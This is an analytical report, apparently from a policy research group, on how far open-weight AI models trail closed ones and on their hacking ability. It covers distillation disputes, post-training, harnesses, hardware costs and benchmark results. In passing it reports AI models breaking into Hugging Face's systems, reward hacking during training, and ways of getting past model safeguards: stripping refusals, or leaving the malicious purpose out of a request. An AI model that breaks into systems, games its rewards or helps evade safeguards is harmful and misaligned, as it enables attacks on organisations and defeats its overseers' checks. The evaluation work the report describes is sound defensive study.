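A small team can build a near-frontier model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and its report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. They warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

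In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that since late 2024 these companies have taken billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say some requests went through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide a customer's location, and that developers also shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

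The next day, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) add in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory offered no evidence. Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private that July, when they told American counterparts in Chengdu that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

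Distillation probably took place, since even the Chinese reply defends the practice. It is much less clear how much of Chinese progress it explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites two more sceptics: Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. Ball's view deserves some weight because his employer is one of the companies whose models the Chinese firms allegedly copied. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures on campaigns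 against Claude measure distillation's share of Chinese progress.

The advisory's details also call for some caution. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the distillation period they give.

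Ten billion distilled tokens would be about one part in 2,700 of the 27 trillion that Z.ai used to pre-train GLM-5, so distillation on that scale can't replace pre-training. It can still matter a great deal after pre-training, when a few thousand well-chosen examples may change how a model works through a problem. A group that distils therefore still needs a capable base model and the computing power to train it further. A small group can also get much of the benefit without distilling anything, because anyone can now download the weights that contain whatever Moonshot learned from Claude.

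### Post-training a public base

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, is the best evidence of how much a developer can add to an existing base. It has the same base model and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, which came out in June, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training. *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (Lv, 2026) reports that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, told investors the extra work had taken a month, in response to critics who said the company could only post-train.

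The method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how Z.ai scaled it up. The model worked in simulated workspaces on long, messy jobs. In one, it had to find out why a machine-learning engineer's training system was slow, fix the problem, and prove that the fix hadn't made the results worse. Z.ai's developers couldn't build enough of these workspaces by hand, so they had AI agents build more.

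A separate grader agent then checked that each task was solvable and scored the attempts. Z.ai counted a grader's verdict only if the grader had accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. The company also had to look for reward hacking, where a model collects the reward without doing the work. It updated the model after individual attempts instead of waiting for a whole batch, and cut the records of long attempts into compressed segments so the model could learn from them.

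| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software engineering (Z.ai's figures) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions, with tools (Z.ai's figures) | 54.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| Artificial Analysis index of nine tests (independent) | 53 | 60 | 61 |

Z.ai's own figures may overstate its models' ability. When it released GLM-5.2, it rated the model's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that couldn't have leaked into the training data. The independent index still supports the same general conclusion as Z.ai's tests. On that index, GLM-5.3 matched Kimi K3, a model almost four times its size.

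The gains were uneven, and GLM-5.3 trails several older or cheaper closed models on tests of general knowledge. Reinforcement learning of this kind works best when a program can check the result, such as whether code runs. A program can also check whether a hack worked, and GLM-5.3's skill at hacking grew faster than Z.ai had expected. Programs mostly can't check results in laboratory biology, so there is less reason to expect a month of similar training to produce the same jump there.

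Other developers have used the same route on a smaller scale. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three weeks of extra training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence before Mistral released the weights. Intel Capital argues that pre-training confined frontier AI to a handful of laboratories, and that reinforcement learning "breaks that open" by letting ordinary companies improve a model on their own work. Intel Capital has invested in Prime Intellect, which sells the tools for doing this, so it has a financial interest in the argument.

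Anybody with GLM-5.2's weights could in principle have done what Z.ai did, but it took a lot of computing power and a staff able to build thousands of realistic tasks. Z.ai hasn't published what that month cost, but its entire research and development budget averaged about $50 million a month in the first half of the year, and GLM-5.3 was only one of its projects. INTELLECT-3 shows that a much smaller company than Z.ai can do reinforcement learning on a large model. There is no public example yet of volunteers producing a jump like the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

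### The software around the model

A model on its own only turns text into text. To work as an agent, it needs a harness, a program that passes it the task, runs the commands it writes, feeds back the results and determines when to stop. A good harness can also break a large job into pieces, keep notes the model would otherwise lose, and check each answer before accepting it.

Small changes in how a model is set up can change its scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which did little more than tell the model how to lay out its answer. CAISI also thinks differences in prompts, harnesses and token limits are the likely reason its results on one popular coding test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Extra time can matter as much as better software. In Z.ai's tests, Kimi K3 completed 36 of 869 hacking exercises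 with a two-hour limit on each, and 70 with a six-hour limit.

Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026), in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*, describe a much more elaborate harness. Prime Agent is Prime Intellect's coding tool, and for two weeks it directed more than 2,000 agents, all running on GLM-5.3, as they rewrote Prime Agent itself in another programming language. The harness worked out which parts of the program depended on which, assigned them to agents in order, and checked the results repeatedly. Prime Intellect did this without training GLM-5.3 itself. But the job suited this approach unusually well, because the new version of the program could be compared with the old one. The company also didn't run GLM-5.3 on the same job without this harness, so the result doesn't show how much the harness added.

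Harnesses are also easy to get. Users had downloaded Prime Agent more than 300,000 times by October 2026. Z.ai ran many of its own tests of GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, a harness made by Anthropic, a competitor whose models are closed. So an open model can use some of the engineering that makes closed products good. A harness helps most where the model succeeds occasionally and the software can detect the success, as in the earlier example about retries. It can't make up for a model that fails at some essential step on every attempt.

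### What it costs to run one

Before a model can do anything, its weights have to fit in a computer's fast memory. The space they need is simple to work out:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model for home use | 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| Arcee Trinity | 400 billion | 800 GB | 400 GB | 200 GB |
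| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

These figures cover only the weights, and a working system needs more memory. A mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the requirement by much. It uses only some of its parameters for each token, but any of them may be needed for the next one, so all of them have to be kept in memory. A good gaming card has 24 or 32 GB, which is enough for the first model in the table but far too little for the others. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Outlook Business, estimated that running Kimi K3 on one's own premises takes equipment worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

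Quantization reduces the memory a model needs but lowers its quality somewhat. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, which appears to be how Z.ai serves it to customers, and still reproduced the developer's published scores on two tests. Going down to 4 bits saves more memory but is more likely to introduce errors.

In April 2026, after Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos set off calls to restrict open models, Lambert drew on these costs to argue in Interconnects that publishing a model's weights doesn't give people a working system. They also need a harness, and the computing and software to run it. Far fewer people can obtain that much hardware than can download the weights. He expected an open Mythos to make the best attackers better without making every teenager on the internet a capable attacker. He said he didn't know how much specialist knowledge had gone into Mythos. If its hacking skill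 came mostly from being very good at code, he thought open developers might stay close behind, because they can learn from the huge amount of public code.

Lambert's three-part division still holds, but the numbers have moved in the attacker's favour. He guessed that Mythos had around 8 trillion parameters and assumed that an open equivalent would be about as large. In September an American developer, cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, judged GLM-5.3 comparable to the preview version of Mythos at building exploits. GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth as many parameters as Lambert assumed.

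An attacker could also rent the hardware instead of buying it. Lambert estimates that a hundred H100 chips cost $10,000 a day, or $100 per chip. A 4-bit copy of GLM-5.3 fits on a single server with eight of these chips, which would cost about $800 a day to rent. The budget of the lone attacker on the RAND scale would cover that server for twelve days, compared with one day for a hundred chips. An 8-bit copy would need two such servers, so the budget would last half as long. These figures are rough and don't account for the skill needed to set up the system.

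Paying by the token is cheaper still for light use, but the attacker then depends on a company that can see the requests. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens, $0.26 per million for input it has recently processed, and $4.40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the more than 200 billion tokens that Prime Agent used for its rewrite would cost at least $52,000 if nearly all were input charged at the $0.26 rate, and up to about $880,000 if all were output. One agent working on one problem costs far less. GLM-5.3 averaged 68 cents a task on the Artificial Analysis index.

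Organisations other than the largest AI companies already run these models privately. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. Uren reports that it then used GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face has expert staff, but some criminal groups do too.

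People with only a home computer have to wait longer, but not very long. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. That is faster than Toner's estimate of a couple of years. But the finding is based on benchmarks, and small models tend to be less dependable on long tasks than their scores suggest.

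### Trainers and adapters

The evidence suggests that new abilities come from a few companies that train large models. The two open models nearest the frontier in the summer of 2026 came from Moonshot and Z.ai, which each raised billions of dollars that July. If such companies stopped publishing, small laboratories could keep training models from scratch, but judging by Arcee's results, they would be at least several months behind where the large open developers are now, and staying even that close would cost more each year. The lag would grow, but small laboratories would probably still reach each level of ability eventually, because a fixed level keeps getting cheaper to reach.

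Adapters, who include large businesses as well as hobbyists, mostly determine who can use those abilities and in what form. They compress models, build harnesses and remove refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee says removing refusals from a model like Z.ai's takes a few thousand dollars of computing. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models while complaining that Chinese firms distil theirs. It is hard to tell where a model came from once somebody has adapted it, renamed it and put it inside another product.

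GLM-5.3 complicates this division because it shows that a published base model can have considerable abilities its developer hasn't yet drawn out. A well-equipped group could therefore adapt a model to be more dangerous than it was on release. A state could certainly do this. A criminal group would need money, chips and unusual expertise, and would usually do better to wait a few months for a company to do the work and publish the result. But a group that did train its own version would have no reason to publish it, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that nobody has done so.

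## How far do open models trail closed ones?

By most estimates from 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by two to six months on general tests and by four to seven months on hacking. On tests whose questions developers can't see in advance, the gap may be eight months or more. The estimates differ partly because researchers test different skills and count the months in different ways.

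### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure the lag by placing all the models on one scale and finding when a closed model first matched the best open model's score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and nobody had. The date of an estimate can therefore matter a good deal.

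Building the scale is harder, because testers don't run every model on every test, and old tests become useless once most models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI handles this with item response theory, which comes from educational testing, according to its *Methodology*. Suppose one pupil gets 70% on an easy exam and another gets 50% on a hard one. Their marks alone don't show who is better. But if other pupils have sat both exams, an examiner can use their results to work out how much harder the second one is, and then compare the first two pupils.

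*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies this idea to AI models, and Epoch uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. A model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult tests, and a test counts as more difficult if capable models score badly on it, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* puts it. That sounds circular, but a computer can look for the values that best fit all the scores at once. A model with capability C, taking a test with difficulty D, should score

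score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Take an invented test with a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.1. A model at 140 should get about 27%, a model at 150 should get 50%, and a model at 160 should get 73%. Models at 190 and 200 should get 98% and 99%, so this test can hardly tell them apart, and the scale needs harder tests to separate them.

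The units are arbitrary, since Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two. Two models with the same overall score may also differ in the skill an attacker needs, so a lag in overall scores is only a rough guide to the potential for misuse. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a version that scores each model on four abilities instead of one.

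### Estimates for general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. The gap in scores was about 7 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and looked for the latest date when the closed frontier was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of recalculations. This rule is generous, because a model that is probably still behind can pass. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher than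 the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

US government tests also suggest a gap of six months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had similar overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap on Epoch's index at only five points on 1 September, and describes it as resetting with each cycle of releases. Mozilla also estimated that open models lag by 4.4 months, using data from METR, a non-profit that rates models by how long the tasks they can finish would take a person. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

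Raschka's figures are the newest. Besides Kimi K3.1 Pro, they cover Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, which was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. The leading Chinese open model was therefore about three months ahead of the leading American one. The lag shows no steady trend in these figures. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

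### Estimates for hacking

In July 2026, AISI published the most detailed public study of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. It tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on short tasks and long simulated attacks.

The 70 short tasks covered skills such as finding software flaws, breaking codes and working out how a finished program operates. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need:

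| Level | Typical person | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The expert level had only eight tasks, so the comparison has the least evidence for the most dangerous skills.

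For the long attacks, AISI used cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with a foothold and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep going through such a long task. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was released.

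AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months combines GLM-5.2's results on the two kinds of test and is not a margin of error. It understates the lag for V4-Pro, which was more than seven months behind on "The Last Ones". AISI considers the cyber ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

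The open models were also cheaper:

| Model | One full-length run on a range | Average cost per short task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The last column compares Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with V4-Pro, using only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. On those tasks, V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5. On the range, one run of Opus cost as much as 71 runs of V4-Pro, but more runs wouldn't help with a step that V4-Pro can never complete. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices and ran the open models through other companies, so the real costs may differ.

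AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Its test networks also lacked active defenders and other common protections, and it didn't penalise models for setting off alarms. The results are therefore a poor guide to whether a model could break into a well-defended company. This affects the estimated lag between open and closed models less, because both faced the same easy conditions. AISI warns that its results can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

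Other tests gave similar results. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, but still judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research measured the lag using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, and found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking task that models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A lag of one doubling period implies that the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could.

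In October 2026, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the lag for GLM-5.3, using a version of Epoch's index built from hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

| Model | Date | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | August 2026 | 160 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | 165 |
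| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Leading in October 2026 | 171 |

Epoch estimates that GLM-5.3 falls between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. It published the estimate on 16 October, a little over seven months after GPT-5.4's release and a little over six months after Mythos Preview's.

AISI and Epoch counted the gap differently, which could make it seem to have widened since AISI's study. AISI counted the time between the two models' releases, while Epoch counted back from October. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 would be about four to five months behind, the same as GLM-5.2 or slightly more on the short tasks. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

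### Why the estimates disagree

The largest known difference in measured lag is between public tests and private ones, whose questions developers aren't supposed to see. Ihle (2026) compared results from nine public and eight private tests and found that open models currently trail closed ones by four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones.

His method tracks progress on each test separately, so it doesn't need a single scale. He marked off each test at intervals, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a mark and the first open model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several marks on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The full comparison used about 110 crossings like these.

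The likely explanation is that developers of open models train more directly for public tests, or let the questions get into their training data. Epoch suggests something similar. In Interconnects, Lambert presumes that Chinese open developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading closed American ones, because they want to appear close behind. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to this focus, and calls their models genuinely strong.

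The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. Ihle's private tests weren't all completely private, and two of the possible leaks favoured closed models. OpenAI had access to material from one mathematics test, and the questions in a set of visual puzzles had passed through closed developers' services. The private group also included all three tests he classed as reasoning, so some of the gap may come from the subject tested rather than from privacy. Still, attackers' problems are rarely copies of a public test, so the private results are probably the better guide to what an open model can do for them.

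Ihle and Mozilla also disagree about whether the gap is closing. Ihle found that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since. Mozilla found that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in less than a year. AISI's results also show the gap narrowing in hacking. The gap may be closing for some skills and growing for others, but none of these trends is long enough to extrapolate with much confidence.

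Long tasks may reveal weaknesses that short ones don't. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the simulated network. When Epoch AI gave models realistic assignments from its own work, open models struggled even with the well-defined ones, according to Mantell and Stewart. But long tasks don't always produce a bigger gap, as Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months shows. Task length also isn't the only factor, since Epoch found open models about seven months behind on a test about photographs of half-built furniture.

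The amount of computing a model gets for each task can matter more than the lag between open and closed models. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. An open model might gain less from extra tokens, but an attacker using a cheap model can afford more tokens than a tester's fixed limit allows.

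Poor hosting can make open models look worse than they are. People who run private tests often use another company's copy of a Chinese model to avoid sending their questions to the developer's servers. If that company sets the model up badly, it may score lower without anyone noticing. This would widen the measured gap most on private tests, so it may account for part of Ihle's result.

Counting unreleased closed models, by contrast, would make the gap longer. Raschka's dates start when a closed model reaches the public, but its developer may have had the same ability for months. Developers may also keep their most capable models to themselves or share them with only a few customers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. If open developers had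 only kept to the earlier trend, they would have needed about seven extra months to match Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 came within five points of it by August.

### What a few months gives defenders

Like Toner, AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic tried to use that time by giving Mythos Preview to selected partners first, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. It also rates GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced four to five months after Glasswing began, as similarly capable to Mythos Preview.

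Epoch also found a surge in public records. Serious software flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. It isn't clear how much of this came from Mythos Preview's abilities, because Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software. But whichever model was responsible, defenders got a great deal of work done in a short time.

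Large technology companies can fix many flaws in a few months. Organisations that are slow to install fixes can't keep up, and they may not have had access to the closed model. Uren reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to act. He thinks the agencies no longer believe governments can confine strong hacking abilities to people with good intentions.

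When a closed model gains a new ability, defenders also can't know whether an open model will match it in three months or twelve. Every estimate here was made after the open model had caught up. The lag also doesn't protect anyone from people who misuse closed models, as the hacker in Ethiopia did.

The figures for hacking can't be used to estimate the gap in biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results, and CAISI's tests show that the gap can vary by ability. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Open models might trail by more in biology because the kind of training that improved GLM-5.3's hacking is harder to do there. But the gap might be smaller for some of the knowledge involved, since every developer can train on published science.

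## What can open models do in hacking tests?

In June 2026, the best open-weight model at hacking could complete some of the steps needed to take over a flawed browser engine, but never all of them. Its successor, published that August, completed them all for 7 of 41 flaws in one test, and researchers used it to break into six successive releases of Firefox. By December, an open model had completed some simulated attacks on a company network with antivirus software and up-to-date machines. Open models still fail often, and most tests leave out obstacles that a real intruder would meet.

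### What the tests measure

An intruder needs a flaw, meaning a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers didn't intend. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), CyberGym tests how well a model can find known flaws. The Italian company Noze objects in *GLM-5.3* that this isn't the same as discovering new ones. It cites the CyberGym paper, in which people sorted through 759 crashes and found nine previously unknown flaws. A crash only suggests that there may be a flaw, and skilled people need time to investigate it.

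ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can build an exploit, which is code or input that turns a flaw into control over a machine or access to its data. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. The model receives a copy of V8 that still has the flaw, along with the fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then builds the most powerful exploit it can, and a program runs the result and awards up to 16 points. Crashing V8 earns a few points, while all 16 require arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker make V8 run any instructions they choose.

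One open model scored over 30% on ExploitBench without once gaining full control, so the score is not a success rate. Anthropic reports that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview reached code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, counting two versions of the test together. Only one other model on the scoreboard reached code execution, on two flaws and with the help of a proprietary harness.

*ExploitGym* covers more kinds of software. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the core of the Linux operating system, and it varies the protections around each flaw to test how much those protections matter. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 for 120, so even the strongest closed models of the spring failed on more than four in five.

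Cyber ranges test whether a model can join many steps into one attack. They usually start the attacker inside the network, as "The Last Ones" does, so they barely test whether a model can choose a victim or break in. Their builders also make sure that a route to the goal exists, while a real company's network may not have one.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 on ExploitBench and a set of hard "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to reach a hidden piece of text.

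| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of points | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Puzzles solved | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

CAISI tested the closed models with their filters off to see the most they could do. People who pay for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 get the filters too, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets all the capability shown in its column. The table therefore overstates how far behind the open model would be for someone who wants to misuse it.

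GLM-5.2 had some built-in safeguards and refused most of 30 requests that CAISI had worded to make a malicious purpose plain. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which have no such wording. An attacker could therefore avoid refusals by leaving out the malicious purpose, without having to remove the safeguards.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together before the weights came out and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it didn't reach code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models reached it on 20, on average. All of K3's points came from partial progress, which may help a skilled person who can finish the exploit but is not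 much use to anyone else.

GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's own report from the same month. A difference of two or three points between models can therefore come from how evaluators ran the test.

K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gives it a way in and tells it to attack.

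One success in ten runs could reflect a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. As in the earlier example of retries, even a 10% rate would be useful to a criminal who can keep starting again. It would be less useful against active defenders, who might notice the first failed run.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios, the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it withheld the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, giving only selected security partners access in the meantime. Z.ai had let the model practise hacking tasks during training and reported a CyberGym score of 84.5%, higher than the score of Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.

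The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai's protections included training the model to reject malicious tasks and, on its own service, screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work. Z.ai also presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced tools for defence.

Several groups have since tested GLM-5.3. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. It scored about 9.8 out of 16 points (61%) on ExploitBench, above the 57.2% CAISI gave Mythos Preview in July. The two scores may not be comparable, because GLM-5.3's is based on the best of three attempts at each flaw, which can raise a score a good deal.

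In a direct comparison by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the web-hosting company Donweb. The difference could easily be chance, so the models were about equal on this task, and both failed most of the time. Fasano and colleagues, who wrote the analysis for Anthropic, also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

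The most detailed account of GLM-5.3's exploits comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which belongs to a government technology agency. On 2 October the institute reported that advanced skill at building exploits had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It based this on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced. On 30 October it published new results for GLM-5.3. The news site 日本時事新聞 describes them in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Each model had one try at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws.

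| Model | Average score out of 16 | Flaws where it reached the top level | Flaws where it reached one of the top three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

Seven of GLM-5.3's eight top-level results were full code execution. At 16 points each, those seven made up about a third of its total score, and the rest came mainly from partial progress on other flaws. Working through all 41 flaws cost about $679 at list prices, or less than $17 a flaw. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview's 122 runs on the same benchmark cost $36,428, or about $300 each. The set-ups differed, so the saving is only approximate.

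The Japanese institute nearly published the opposite result, because GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points in its first attempt, well below GLM-5.2. The institute then found in the records that the model had never submitted anything to the scoring program on 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed three settings in the harness that affected how the model's earlier reasoning was returned to it, and the average rose to 8.34. Better settings therefore made a bigger difference than a new version of the model. A user without the skill to check the records might have decided that GLM-5.3 was useless, but others can copy the right settings once somebody has found them. The institute warns against treating a low score as proof that a model lacks an ability.

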